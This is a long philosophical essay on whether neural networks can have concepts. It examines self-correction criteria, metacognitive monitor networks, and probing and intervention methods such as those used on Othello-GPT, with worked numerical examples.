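Counting the training program as part of the system would not enable the system to notice its own mistakes. The larger system does compute errors and correct itself, but only against the labels it was given. If the labeller had marked every lamp post as a tree, the system would have "corrected" itself until it classified lamp posts as trees, and nothing in it could have detected the mistake. Including the person who labels the photographs would solve this problem, but only by adding someone who already has the concept.

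Children also depend on other people to tell them when they have used a word wrongly, so needing outside help to learn can't disqualify a network from having concepts. Having a concept depends on what the learner can do afterwards. A child who has been told that a tall sunflower isn't a tree may later call a giant hogweed a tree, then notice its soft stem and take the word back with no adult present. The tree network can't correct itself in this way once its training has ended.

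The network could just as easily output 0.97 for the lamp post as a number near 0.5, which might look like doubt. Either way, no other part of the network uses that number to trigger a second check of the input.

The third criterion requires an organism to improve because it detects its own errors. The tree network improves during training, but it fails this criterion too because the improvement comes from an external error signal. A test that only compared accuracy before and after training would not reveal this failure.

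### Must a thinker know that it can be wrong?

Donald Davidson also connected concepts with error, but he required much more than Allen does. A dog that barks up a tree after a cat can tell cats from other things, but for Davidson this does not give it the concept of a cat, or the belief that the cat is in the tree. To have that belief, the dog would need many others, for instance that cats are animals that can climb, and it would need to understand that it could be mistaken.

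Battaglino (2013), in *Dominio conceptual en criaturas sin lenguaje*, sets out Davidson's argument that having a belief requires having the concept of belief, which in turn requires language. In Davidson's example, you believe there is a coin in your pocket and are surprised to find none. You come to think that your earlier belief was false, so you have the idea of a reality that does not depend on what you believe. Davidson thought that only a creature that interprets the speech of others could have this idea, and he concluded that animals without language have no beliefs.

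The first step, that belief requires understanding that one can be mistaken, is too demanding. A dog that looks for its ball under the sofa, fails to find it and then looks behind the door has changed its behaviour because the ball was not where it expected. Battaglino cites the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who argued that animals correct their beliefs by their perceptions all the time and so have a rudimentary grasp of the difference between true and false. Davidson could reply that changing course after a mistake is not the same as understanding that one made a mistake. That is correct, but he would still need to explain why belief requires that understanding. The coin example does not explain this, because it describes a creature that already has the concept of belief.

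The second step also faces objections. *The Nonlinguistic Mind*, a thesis on animal cognition, argues that if concepts required language, nobody could explain how anyone acquires them. A child learning its first word has to connect the word with something, and on Davidson's view it has no concept yet to connect it with. The thesis also cites crows and amazon parrots that can match relations: after seeing two identical shapes, they choose another identical pair over a mismatched one, even when the new shapes look nothing like the old ones. The thesis takes this as a reason to credit the birds with concepts of same and different.

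John Haugeland's essay "Authentic Intentionality" shifts the emphasis from the concept of belief to commitment. For Haugeland, genuine thought about things requires thinkers to understand themselves as answerable to those things. They must commit to upholding the shared ways of understanding those things, and be ready to find that those ways need revision. A botanist who finds a plant that does not fit the standard key for identifying trees should first suspect a careless observation and then, if the observation holds up, begin to suspect the key. A network that withdrew its answer about the wallpaper would satisfy Allen's second criterion without taking on any such responsibility.

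On Haugeland's view, no account of the brain as a computing network could fully explain this kind of thought. Some philosophers disagree, proposing that the standards come from statistical regularities in the environments in which our sensory systems evolved and developed. This may explain how a brain comes to have an internal standard, but not why a thinker should hold on to it when dropping it would be easier. Suppose a network can detect conflicts between its answers and an internal standard, and learns in whatever way reduces them. It could remove the conflicts by improving its answers, or by letting the standard drift until lamp posts count as trees. Allen's third criterion rules out the drift, because it requires the organism to get better at discriminating Xs. But if having the concept of a tree required Haugeland's commitment to the standard, small children and almost all animals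 would lack the concept.

### A parrot and its colours

*Animal minds and the possession of concepts* (Newen and Bartels, 2007) looks for a position between Davidson's and the view that being able to sort things is enough to have a concept. Its conditions do not include noticing one's own mistakes, which Allen treats as evidence of a concept.

Newen and Bartels's main case is Alex, an African grey parrot that the biologist Irene Pepperberg studied for thirty years. When Pepperberg showed him an object and asked "What color?" or "What shape?", he answered correctly about 80 per cent of the time. He could call the same green, round object "green" the first time and "round" the second, so his answers depended on the question as well as the object. A dog named Rico, by contrast, learned names for up to 200 objects, but Newen and Bartels think he was identifying particular things without classifying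 them.

Battaglino draws four conditions from such cases. The animal must represent an object as distinct from its properties, and it must be able to represent other properties of the same object. Its representations must be fairly stable and independent of what it is currently perceiving, so that it can use them in different situations. It must also have a small network of related concepts, so that it represents red as a colour, different from green and unlike a shape.

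*Conceptuality as a demarcation criterion for knowledge-that versus knowledge-how*, a later text that builds on this work, tightens the condition of independence. The extra stimulus must stand for a category, and merely switching an animal from one learned response to another is not enough. In the text's example, a waiter has carried cups for years without attending to their shapes. Told that some cups are tall and cylindrical and others flat and bowl-shaped, he begins to notice that the coffee moves differently in each kind, and to think of the job in those terms. He could already carry both kinds without spilling, but now he can also classify them, and his own handling of them, by shape.

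The tree network fails these conditions even more clearly than it fails Allen's. It has one output, and it can represent neither the oak's height nor its colour. But engineers could give it two more input units, one for the question "What colour?" and one for "What shape?", add some output units, and train it on labelled answers. It could then give different answers about the same photograph, as Alex did, but it still could not detect any of its mistakes. One could fairly ask whether its question units stand for categories or only switch it between two learned routines, and the same question applies to Alex. Conversely, a network might withdraw its answer about the wallpaper and learn from the experience without having any broader category, such as plant, to put trees in.

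These two proposals have a common source. Allen and Hauser had named two signs that a representation functions as a concept: the animal can use information from various perceptions in a range of situations, and it can change what it takes as evidence. Newen and Bartels develop the first sign, while Allen's 1999 criteria develop the second. Newen continued to stress flexibility when he and Tobias Starzak later proposed four criteria for animal belief. The first is flexible use of information about the world, according to Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *What it means when animals have beliefs* (2020). Allen's test is harder to pass by training on the right answers, which is a reason to prefer it for networks. But if Alex has the concept of green because of how he uses it, then noticing mistakes is not the only reason to credit an animal with concepts.

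### Blood on the socks

Allen intends his criteria as good evidence that an animal has a concept, but not as necessary or sufficient conditions for having one. He compares them to finding a victim's blood on someone's socks. The blood is a good reason to think that the socks' owner is a murderer, but a murderer may have clean socks, and an innocent person may have bloodstained ones.

One objection to this comparison is that we knew what murder was before anyone looked at the socks, and blood on socks has nothing to do with what the word means. We have no such prior understanding of what it means for an animal without language to have a concept, so when Allen says which abilities would justify the word, he is partly deciding what it should mean. Observation can show whether a monkey detects its own errors, but it can't show that error detection is the right thing to look for. Allen's central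 claim is therefore a conceptual proposal, although he presents his approach as empirical. The objection is a good one, and his own argument supports it, because if only a concept could explain error detection, then detecting errors would be sufficient for having one.

But neither Allen's argument nor the objection to it shows that error detection is necessary for having a concept, as the self-correction condition requires. Both Allen's criteria and the self-correction condition concern what a thinker is able to do, so a forester who has the concept of a tree but never mistakes anything for one, and therefore has no misuse to notice, is not a counterexample.

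A person who believes that arthritis can occur in muscles is a harder case. They may be unable to discover the mistake alone, yet we still say that their belief is about arthritis. Perhaps it is enough that they would accept a doctor's correction. But the tree network also changes when it is corrected from outside, so anyone who defends the condition this way has to explain why a doctor's remark counts and a label does not. One answer is that the person can weigh the remark against other things they know, including how much to trust the doctor.

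A third case counts more heavily against the condition. If a brain injury left the forester unable to notice any mistakes about trees but changed nothing else, the forester would still plan plantings, know that oaks grow from acorns and be able to describe a beech to a visitor. It would be strange to say the injury had removed the forester's concept of a tree. One could say that the ability to notice mistakes is needed to acquire the concept but not to keep it, though that is a weaker condition.

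### An argument that error detection is necessary

Many philosophers agree that a representation must be capable of being wrong. In *Interaction and Representation*, the philosopher Mark Bickhard argues that a system with a representation must also be able to detect when the representation is wrong. He calls this "system detectable error" and applies his argument to animals and machines alike.

A frog may flick its tongue at a pebble. On one popular theory, the frog's internal state represents flies because similar states helped its ancestors catch flies, so the state is mistaken when a pebble causes it. Bickhard replies that the frog knows nothing about its ancestors and could not compare their history with its present state. Only an outside observer could do that, so the error exists only for the observer. He concludes that on this theory the representation also exists only for the observer.

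Bickhard makes the check for error depend on action, because checking a representation directly against the world would require the frog to represent the world correctly by some other means, which would raise the same problem again. On his account, before the frog flicks its tongue, its nervous system marks out an internal state that should follow, such as the one that normally comes with swallowing a fly. The nervous system needs only a pointer to this state, not a representation of it, much as a computer program can store the address of a routine without describing what the routine does. If the frog ends up in some other state, the expectation has failed, and because this failure occurs inside the frog, it can change what the frog does next.

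The argument depends on what it takes for something to be a representation "for the system". Someone who thinks that a state's content comes from evolutionary history can agree that the frog cannot consult that history but deny that it needs to. People use words with their ordinary meanings without knowing how the words came to have them. If a state's history can give it content in a similar way, then the frog can be wrong about the pebble without finding out. Bickhard's second argument, which is harder to dismiss, is that a system that cannot detect its errors cannot use them to guide what it does, and so cannot learn to represent anything new. Any apparent learning in such a system depends on something that a designer has already built in. This fairly describes how the tree network learned about trees, using labels that someone else had supplied.

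Bickhard's requirement applies to all machines, including connectionist networks, and Allen's criteria are about organisms, but Andy Clark and the psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith wrote about networks specifically. They held that ordinary connectionist networks are good models of the representations children start with, but that modeling the representations children develop later requires extending the networks in some way. They were interested in how a child comes to re-represent what it already knows, which is different from catching a mistake. For the tree network, though, the two may require similar additions, since to check its classification of the lamp post it would need some part that takes that classification as an input.

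## How can one part of a network judge and correct another?

Engineers could easily add a part to the tree network that takes the network's answer about the lamp post as an input. Whether that part could detect that the answer is wrong, and not just uncertain, depends on the evidence available to it.

### Doubting an answer and rejecting it

Suppose the hidden units combine everything they have found in a photograph into one number, x. The network answers "tree" if x is above 0 and "not a tree" if it is below. The evidence is noisy. Across photographs of trees, x follows a normal distribution with a mean of +1 and a variance of 1, and across photographs of other things it follows one with a mean of −1 and the same variance. If half of all the photographs show trees, the odds that a given photograph shows one are the height of the first curve at x divided by the height of the second. The natural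 logarithm of these odds is very simple:

log-odds for "tree" = (x + 1)²/2 − (x − 1)²/2 = 2x

We convert log-odds to a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)), so log-odds of 0 mean 50 per cent. Suppose the lamp post gives x = 0.3. The log-odds are then 0.6, so the probability of a tree is about 65 per cent and the network answers "tree". That 65 per cent is first-order confidence, which is confidence calculated from the same evidence that produced the answer.

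A monitor with access only to x could never conclude that the answer was wrong. The network always gives the answer that x favours, so its confidence in that answer is 1 / (1 + e^(−2|x|)), which cannot fall below 50 per cent. At x = 0.01 it is 50.5 per cent, and the monitor could report serious doubt. But it could judge the answer wrong only if x made the other answer more likely, and in that case the network would have given the other answer. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, derive the same lower limit for models of human confidence.

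Suppose the monitor also receives further evidence, y, perhaps from units that measure whether the trunk narrows towards the top. Let y follow the same two distributions as x, with independent noise. The log-odds from the two sources add, giving 2x + 2y. If y = −1.2 for the lamp post, the total is 0.6 − 2.4 = −1.8. The probability of a tree drops to about 14 per cent, so the monitor has detected an error. Confidence that also draws on further evidence about the answer is second-order confidence.

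Over 1,000 photographs, the network alone would get about 841 right. The monitor would catch about 107 of the 159 errors and wrongly reject about 27 of the right answers. A network that used both x and y from the start would do exactly as well without a monitor. The monitor is still more than a better classifier that runs later, because its confidence is about an answer the system has already given and still stores. If the second answer replaced the first, nothing would register that the first had been a mistake, and the system would be like the automatic door that closes once nobody is there.

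Fleming and Daw call a model that adds y to x "postdecisional". They keep the term "second-order" for a stricter case, in which the monitor has its own evidence and receives the network's answer but has no access to x. It therefore has to treat the answer as evidence. The tree network is right about 84 per cent of the time, so the answer "tree" multiplies the odds of a tree by 84/16, which adds about 1.67 to the log-odds. The monitor's own evidence, y = −1.2, lowers them by 2.4, leaving −0.73, or about a 32 per cent chance of a tree. The monitor still rejects the answer, but less firmly than it would if it had access to x, which was barely above zero.

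The stricter model treats people's own answers as clues, so it predicts that they will judge those answers better after giving them than before. Fleming and Daw found support for this in an experiment by Siedlecka and colleagues, in which people decided whether a word solved an anagram. Those who rated their confidence after deciding separated right from wrong answers better than those who rated it first. The model also predicts lower confidence after the decision. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* reports two later experiments in which people again judged their answers better when they had information about their own action, though confidence fell in only one of them. So there is fair evidence that human self-assessment depends on more than x.

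People often notice their own mistakes without being told. Yeung and Summerfield (2012), in *Metacognition in human decision-making*, conclude from a review of the research that confidence and error detection both rely on processing that continues after the decision. So a person can detect a mistake without looking again, by using information from the first look that they had not yet used when they decided.

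The monitor's evidence must differ from the evidence behind the answer, however. In Fleming and Daw's model, the monitor misses more errors as its evidence becomes more closely correlated with the decider's, and it misses all of them if the two are identical. Good confidence ratings don't prove that a network has a monitor. As a stimulus gets stronger, people's confidence typically rises when their answer is right and falls when it is wrong, but even a model that uses only the evidence behind its answer reproduces this pattern. A network could therefore show the pattern and still be unable to judge any of its answers wrong.

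### What correction adds

Detecting errors improves nothing unless the system can also repair them. Suppose a network gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right. Its monitor flags 25 of them, including 15 of the 20 errors, and the network then revises whatever the monitor has flagged. Revision repairs 12 of the 15 errors but spoils 3 of the 10 right answers:

right answers after revision = 80 + 12 − 3 = 89

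Of the 11 remaining errors, the monitor missed five, revision failed to repair three, and revision created three.

We can see how much of this improvement is due to the monitor by replacing it with one that flags 25 answers at random. On average, it will flag 5 errors and 20 right answers. Revision still repairs 80 per cent of the errors and spoils 30 per cent of the right answers it is given, so it repairs 4 and spoils 6, leaving 78 right answers. Reconsidering all 100 answers would leave 72. At these rates, revision increases the number of right answers only when more than 3 in every 11 flagged answers are wrong.

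A rise in the score after revision is therefore weak evidence of self-judgement. If revision spoiled only 5 per cent of right answers, random flagging would raise the score to 83. Self-judgement should instead be measured by how much better the network does than it would with random flags. A network could also judge its answers well but revise them poorly, and its score might then fall.

### Knowledge in a network and knowledge for it

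For connectionist networks, the idea that a system must do something with its own knowledge goes back to "The Cognizer's Innards" (Clark and Karmiloff-Smith, 1993). They argued that what an ordinary network learns is knowledge in the system but not yet knowledge "to the system". The network can express it only by performing the task it was trained on.

Geoffrey Hinton's 1986 family-tree network learned to complete statements such as "Maria is the wife of Roberto" about an English and an Italian family. Each person had a separate input unit, so nothing in the inputs marked anyone as Italian, yet some hidden units came to respond to nationality. In *Consciousness and metarepresentation* (2007), Cleeremans, Timmermans and Pasquali accept that the network is sensitive to nationality but deny that it knows anything about nationality, because no part of the network can use those hidden units for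 anything except naming relatives.

Karmiloff-Smith thought that children get past this stage by representational redescription, in which they recode knowledge from a practised routine into a form that other processes can use. In *Cognizers' Innards and Connectionist Nets*, Abrahamsen (1993) describes a test in which Karmiloff-Smith asked children to draw "a man that does not exist". At three or four, children can draw a person only by running through the whole routine. They gradually learn to use its parts separately, so that at about five they can leave out a leg, and a year or two later they can swap an arm and a leg.

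McClelland (2021), in *Representational Redescription*, stresses that on Karmiloff-Smith's account, success rather than failure drives redescription. A French-speaking child who has been using "un mouchoir" correctly for both "a handkerchief" and "one handkerchief" may start to say "un de mouchoir" for the second. The phrase is wrong, but the child has begun to separate two meanings of "un" that the earlier routine did not distinguish. So a learner can redescribe its knowledge without detecting an error, and this may make its performance worse for a while. Redescription would give a monitor access to the network's judgments, because a part that can treat "the network took this for a tree" as an item in its own right could check whether that judgment is true.

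Clark and Karmiloff-Smith suggested copying a trained network and pruning the least relevant units from the copy. This would leave a simpler version for other uses while the original carried on with its task. Abrahamsen considered this the most original idea in their paper but pointed out that nobody had yet built it. She also doubted that the children's drawings require new representations. A child who already has the concepts of arm and leg may learn to use them to find the joints in the drawing routine, which would require a new process but not a redescribed copy of the routine. She acknowledged a difficulty with this account. A general-purpose process should improve all of a child's skills at about the same time, whereas Karmiloff-Smith held that each skill develops separately.

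Dennett (1993), in *Learning and Labeling*, argued that redescription depends on language. A child hears "Hot! Don't touch the stove!" and repeats it near the stove, at first with little idea of what it means. The words become familiar objects that the child can store and examine later. In Dennett's view, our first manipulable concepts grow out of such labels. A dog may have a sort of concept of cats, but it cannot wonder whether cats are animals. Clark and Karmiloff-Smith thought Dennett had the order backwards, since learning a language may itself require the ability to redescribe. The dispute matters less for the self-correction condition than it may seem to. A monitor has to represent an answer and some evidence against it in order to reject it, but it does not have to consider trees in general. The researchers who next took up the problem tried to get networks without any language to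 represent an answer and the evidence against it.

### Networks that bet on their own answers

Cleeremans, Timmermans and Pasquali connected pairs of networks so that the second could monitor the first. In their first simulation, the first network had 20 input units for the shape of a digit, 5 hidden units and 10 output units, one for each digit. The second network received the activity of the 5 hidden units and learned to reproduce the state of all 35 of the first network's units, but it made no judgements. After 50 to 100 passes through the digits, it had reduced its error by a larger proportion than the first network had. The hidden activity therefore held information about the first network's overall state that the first network could not yet use.

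In the second simulation, the observer network had to judge the first network's answers. The first network now had 7 inputs (one for each bar of a digit on a digital watch), 100 hidden units and 10 outputs. Its hidden units fed into the observer, which had 100 hidden units of its own and two outputs, one for a high bet and one for a low bet. The observer was trained to bet high when the first network identified the digit correctly and low when it did not. The two networks were trained simultaneously for 200 passes.

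The first network improved steadily until it made no mistakes. The second began well, fell to chance at about the fortieth pass, and then improved again. Cleeremans and colleagues attribute its early success to betting low by default, which was safe while the first network was nearly always wrong. They describe the low point as the moment when the second network stopped doing this and began learning to distinguish good answers from bad ones.

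The curve is poor evidence that the second network learned to judge individual answers. A network that ignored the hidden units and always bet on the more common outcome would produce roughly the same curve. It would be right 90 per cent of the time at the start, when the first network was guessing among ten digits. Its success would fall to 50 per cent when the first network was right half the time, and then rise to 100. At the fortieth pass, when the first network was right about half the time and only judging individual answers could have helped, the second network did no better than chance.

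Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans (2010), in *Know thyself*, simulated three experiments in which Persaud, McLeod and Cowey asked people to bet on their own decisions. One tested GY, a man with blindsight, who can often locate things in part of his visual field without being aware of seeing them. In another, people studied strings of letters generated by an artificial grammar, such as "TSXVPP", and then judged whether new strings followed the same rules. Most did better than chance but could not bet well on their judgements.

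For these two experiments, the first network had to reproduce its input pattern on its output units. A layer of comparators sat between the two networks, with one comparator for each pair of input and output units. Each comparator's activation was the difference between its two units, so if an input was 1 and the matching output was 0.3, the activation was 0.7. A training program performs the same subtraction, but here the result is an activation inside the network, which other units can use while the network is running. The second network received all these differences as input, and its output was a high or low bet.

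The comparators need no labels because the correct output in this task is the input itself. This is also their main limitation. A photograph of a lamp post has no label, so a comparator of this kind could check whether the tree network had copied the photograph well, but not whether the photograph showed a tree.

To make the second network's skill general, Pasquali and colleagues trained the pair on random patterns before the grammar task. They then reset the first network to its starting weights and kept the second as it was. The second network then bet on answers about letter strings that were new to it. In the table, a good bet is a high bet on a right answer or a low bet on a wrong one, and the last two columns are calculated from the counts that Pasquali and colleagues report.

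| Condition | Answers right | Good bets | Right after a high bet | Right after a low bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locating faint stimuli | 78.5% | 48.5% | 94% | 72% |
| Locating clear stimuli | 80% | 66% | 92% | 66% |
| Grammar, short training | 72% | 56% | 81% | 65% |
| Grammar, long training | 98% | 65% | 99% | 96% |

The second networks made fewer good bets than they would have by always betting high, which would have scored 80 per cent with clear stimuli and 98 per cent after long grammar training. But in every condition, the first network was right more often when the second bet high than when it bet low. Fleming and Daw distinguish a judge's sensitivity (how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones) from its bias (how confident it tends to be overall). The second networks had some sensitivity and a strong bias towards low bets.

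This also weakens the comparison with GY. With faint stimuli, the networks' bets were a useful guide to their accuracy, but GY's were not, since he was right after 67 per cent of his high bets and 76 per cent of his low ones. Pasquali and colleagues see a match because he and the networks both bet badly overall with these stimuli.

The third simulation modelled a gambling task in which players choose repeatedly from four decks of cards and learn from wins and losses which decks are best. A comparator was impossible because the input does not include the right choice. The second network took the first network's hidden units as input and learned from the outcome of each card. When its learning rate was low, good betting developed later than good deck choices, as it did in people. When the rate was high, betting followed the choices closely. Of the three designs, this is the closest to what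 the tree network would need, but it depended on win-or-loss feedback after every card.

The Brussels group built these models to study consciousness and did not claim that any of the networks was conscious. The models' main shortcoming for the self-correction condition is that the second network cannot influence the first, as Cleeremans (2014) concedes in *Connecting Conscious and Unconscious Processing*. However good the second network's bets become, the first network gives the same answers it would have given alone.

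### What integration requires

Integration is the part of the self-correction condition that these networks lack. Three ways of adding a monitor to the tree network show why it matters.

Engineers could add a separate checker, a second network that receives the same photographs and lists the answers it judges wrong. The list might be very accurate, but the tree network would go on classifying the lamp post as a tree. There would also be little reason to call this self-judgement. Fleming and Daw point out that their calculation is the same whether we judge our own decision or someone else's. Their stricter model starts with two people, one who decides and one who rates the decision. So second-order confidence alone does not make the judge and the judged one thinker.

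A monitor could instead read the tree network's hidden activity, as the betting network for digits did. It would then have information about how the answer was produced, and might learn that a strong vertical edge with no bark texture often leads to a mistake. Because the 20 hidden units carry more information than the single number x, the monitor could sometimes judge an answer to be more likely wrong than right. But it could not recover information that the hidden units had discarded, which might include whether a trunk narrows towards the top. Influence would also still run only from the tree network to the monitor.

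In the third design, the monitor's verdict goes back into the network. When confidence in "tree" falls to 14 per cent, the signal makes the network process the photograph again with more weight on the shape of the trunk, and the output changes. The verdict can also affect learning. Suppose the network uses the monitor's 0.14 in place of a label in the delta rule, with its own output at 0.65, a hidden unit at 0.8 and a learning rate of 0.1:

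change of weight = 0.1 × (0.14 − 0.65) × 0.8 ≈ −0.04

The weight falls, so the network becomes slightly less likely to classify similar lamp posts as trees, even though nobody labelled this photograph. Of the three designs, only this one could meet Allen's criterion that the learner improve because it detects its own errors. It is also risky, because whenever the monitor wrongly rejects a real tree, the same rule trains the network to reject similar trees.

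Redrawing a network's boundary does not make it integrated, because integration depends on which parts affect which while the system is in use. *Pre-Determinant Cognition in Neural Networks* (Verhaegh, 2009) counts a neural network's learning algorithm as part of the network. By that definition, backpropagation is already one part of the tree network correcting another, but it still depends on outside labels and stops when training ends.

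Mutual influence isn't enough to make two networks one thinker either. Two foresters who check each other's work influence each other's answers and learn from doing so, but they remain two thinkers, each with their own concept of a tree. A defender of the condition could say that one forester's verdict reaches the other only as a remark, which the other has to understand and may reject, while an integrated monitor acts directly on the states that produce the answer. This seems right, but it makes integration a matter of degree, and no one has said how much is enough. A checker that sends its objections back as new inputs, which the first network has learned to weigh against other evidence, would fall somewhere between the foresters and the integrated monitor.

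### Who judges the monitor?

If a network needs a monitor to have the concept of a tree, the monitor may seem to need one too, because judging that a lamp post is not a tree looks like a use of the same concept. If every use of a concept has to be open to correction, a second monitor must judge the first, a third must judge the second, and so on, so no finite network could have any concepts.

A monitor can correct another part of a network without being infallible. The monitor that raised the score from 80 to 89 missed a quarter of the errors, and 10 of its 25 flags were false alarms. This is only part of the answer, because it does not explain what makes the monitor's own mistakes correctable.

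A better reply is that each part can check the other. In the worked example, the monitor's signal outweighed the evidence for "tree" because x was weak. If x had been 2, the log-odds would have been 4 − 2.4, or 1.6, and "tree" would have remained about 83 per cent likely. Neither source of evidence outweighs the other in every case, so there is no final judge that is itself beyond correction. People do something similar with the stick that looks bent in water. They usually trust their fingers over their eyes, but someone with numb fingers might reasonably do the opposite.

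This reply works only for integrated systems. It does not cover the betting networks, which assess the first network's answer but cannot let that answer count against the bet. It also does not solve the problem of shared errors, since two parts that make the same mistake will confirm each other in it. If both respond to tall things with something bushy at the top, a lamp post with a hanging basket will pass every check. This limits what self-correction can achieve, but it is not a regress, and humans face the same limit.

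In 2007, Cleeremans and colleagues considered a related objection that if a representation is not conscious by itself, adding a second representation about it should not help, because the second is also only a representation. They replied that the second one has a different job, because it informs the system about its own states. Likewise, a monitor's contribution is its relation to the answer, and it can have that relation whether or not anything monitors it.

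### One network or two?

The designs from Brussels used two networks, but the argument doesn't require two. Fleming and Daw leave open how the evidence behind the answer comes to differ from the evidence behind the confidence. The two could run along separate pathways, or the evidence behind the confidence could be the activity of the same circuits a moment later. In either case, the later judgement needs access to the answer and to some information that did not determine it.

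The tree network fails on both counts because activation passes through it only once. If engineers fed its output back in as an extra input and let it process the photograph again, the same hidden units could produce the answer on the first pass and assess it on the second. The monitor would then be a stage in the network's activity rather than a separate set of units. The network would still need to use the photograph differently on the second pass, because repeating the first would give it the same evidence and leave it unable to reject its first answer. A language model likewise uses the same weights to write an answer and then reread it, although the confidence signals researchers have measured in such models may or may not amount to a monitor.

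Evidence about the brain does not clearly favour either arrangement. Fleming and Daw cite work by Del Cul and colleagues in which damage to the prefrontal cortex altered people's reports of what they saw more than it affected their performance, which suggests that judging and deciding are partly separate. People also notice some errors so quickly that the evidence against the response must have been building up alongside it. But Maniscalco and Lau found that a model in which confidence is a noisy reading of the decision evidence fitted people's ratings better than one with two parallel streams. Fleming and Daw can make a single model behave either way by changing how noisy and how closely correlated the two kinds of evidence are, so ratings alone may not show which arrangement the brain uses.

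An artificial network can be tested more directly. Researchers can disable some of its units and check whether it still sorts photographs as well as before but no longer catches its mistakes. If so, those units work as a monitor, whether or not the designers labelled them as a separate part. If every change that impairs the judging also impairs the sorting, the two tasks share units. The network can still meet the self-correction condition, which requires the judgement to affect the answer but does not require different units to produce each.

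## What makes a pattern inside a network stand for something in the world?

When a monitor makes a network withdraw the answer "tree", it corrects a mistake about trees only if the network's states are about trees. The self-correction condition therefore requires grounding. Nobody assigned meanings to the 20 hidden units, so if their activity is about trees, something other than an interpreter must make it so.

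For this hidden activity to represent trees, it might be enough that someone can tell from it whether a photograph shows a tree. We might also require that the network use that information, or that the activity can misrepresent trees. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding required all three in 2023, as Yetman (2025) explains in *Representation in large language models*.

### Reading information out of a network

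Researchers read information out of a network with a probe, a small classifier that they train on the network's internal activity. They run inputs through the trained network without changing its weights, record the activity of one layer, and train the probe to predict some property of each input from that activity (Belinkov 2021, *Probing Classifiers*). If the probe does well on new inputs, the layer carries information about that property.

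A probe for trees would add little to the tree network, because the output unit already turns a weighted sum of the hidden activations into an answer, as a probe would. Probes are more informative about properties that nobody trained the network to report. For example, we could label each photograph for whether it has bright sky along the top, fit 20 new weights, and perhaps find that we can predict this label from the hidden activations too.

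Yetman defines the information that one thing carries about another as a drop in uncertainty:

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

The information that Y carries about X is H(X) − H(X | Y), where H(X) is the uncertainty about X and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once we know Y. If half of the photographs show trees, the uncertainty is 1 bit. Suppose a pattern of hidden activity appears for 90 per cent of the trees and 10 per cent of the other things. Knowing whether the pattern is present leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the pattern carries about 0.53 bits of information about trees. But carrying information isn't enough to make one thing stand for another, because the formula gives the same result in both directions. Trees also carry 0.53 bits of information about the pattern, yet they don't stand for activity in a network.

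The sand ridges on Allen's seabed show even more clearly that this test is too weak. A geologist could fit a probe to measurements of the ridges and read off the direction of the waves. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that if representing is a matter of carrying information, there is no special barrier to language models representing the world. That is true, but the same standard would let the seabed represent the world too.

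A probe's success can also come from the probe. Belinkov reports that probes extract a good deal even from networks with randomised weights, and that a powerful probe may simply memorise its training examples. Hewitt and Liang proposed a check in which the probe also has to learn random labels, which it can do only by memorising:

selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

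A probe that scores 95 per cent on the real labels and 90 per cent on the random ones has a selectivity of only 5 points. Simple linear probes, which compute one weighted sum, tend to have higher selectivity than complex ones. Ravichander and colleagues trained models on data in which one property never varied and so could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to detect that property.

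Even a selective probe may have found the wrong property. Yetman describes a study in which Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes to separate true statements from false ones using the activity of LLaMA, a language model. The probes did well at first, but their accuracy fell sharply on negated versions of the statements, in some cases to below chance. They had probably found a property that correlated with truth in the original statements. A probe's failure also proves little, since a better probe might have succeeded.

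### Changing the pattern

To find out whether a network uses some information, researchers change the pattern that carries it and see what happens. Suppose a probe has found a "sky direction", a list of 20 numbers describing how the hidden activity differs when there is sky in the photograph. The researchers show the tree network a potted fig in a hotel lobby and add the sky direction to the hidden activity:

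altered activity = original activity + strength × sky direction

Before the change, the output unit received a sum of −0.85, which an S-shaped activation function turned into 0.30, or "not a tree". The change raises the sum by 2, to 1.15, and the output becomes 0.76, or "tree", although every pixel is the same. The network therefore uses information about the sky to detect trees, which the probe alone could not show. Researchers changed the activity of Claude 3 Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge pattern in much the same way, and they can also inject a concept to test whether a model detects it.

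The best-known case is Othello-GPT, a small language model that Li and colleagues trained on millions of lists of moves from the board game Othello. The lists included nothing about the rules or the board. At its best, the model produced legal moves 99.99 per cent of the time. The researchers also retrained it with a quarter of the possible lines of play missing. In tests that included those lines, its moves were still legal 99.98 per cent of the time, so it had not just memorised sequences.

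Nanda and colleagues then trained a linear probe to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty". When they changed a square from "yours" to "mine" in the model's activity, its predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. Li and colleagues had needed more complex probes because they classified squares as "black" or "white", which did not match how the model represented the board.

The new moves fitted the new board, which matters because Yetman requires the change in behaviour to make sense given what the pattern supposedly represents. If damaging a "noun" pattern in a language model left its grammar intact but made it confuse dogs with horses, the pattern would not represent nouns.

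An intervention that changes nothing is harder to interpret, because the network may carry the same information in two places and still use one copy when the other is altered. Networks also use different information at different times. Late in a game, Othello-GPT often computed its next move before it computed the state of the board, probably because almost every empty square is legal by then. One pattern can also carry several kinds of information, so Harding proposes checking that probes for other properties give the same readings after the intervention.

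Yetman concludes that some of what language models do depends on representations, but leaves open whether these represent the world or only text. Othello-GPT was trained only on lists of moves. Its internal patterns might stand for squares on a board, or for something about the lists that corresponds to squares, and the intervention would have had the same result either way.

### Do single units hold human concepts?

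*Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (Räz, 2023) is a philosophical review of what such methods have found in networks that classify images. Räz treats having a concept as a set of abilities, including the ability to represent some of what follows from the concept, such as that a cat is an animal and usually has fur. One network trained to recognise scenes such as airfields and hangars developed units that respond to aeroplanes, although "aeroplane" was not a class it had to predict. Räz takes results like this as evidence that networks learn relations between concepts as well as which things fall under them.

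Researchers identify a network's concepts from examples, but a set of examples always fits more than one concept. Räz suggests that where we see an aeroplane, the network may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars. Combining several methods and testing them on artificial images would help only to some extent.

In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) sets a stricter standard. A part of a network represents a concept if it becomes active for instances of the concept and if removing or altering it removes or alters the concept's contribution to the network's predictions. Freiesleben finds mixed evidence that networks learn human concepts. Engineers can reuse much of a trained network for a new task, which would not work if it had learned only the quirks of its first set of images. But noise that people cannot see can make a classifier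 label a panda as a gibbon. Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn some concepts that people use and some that they do not, such as a texture typical of sweaters.

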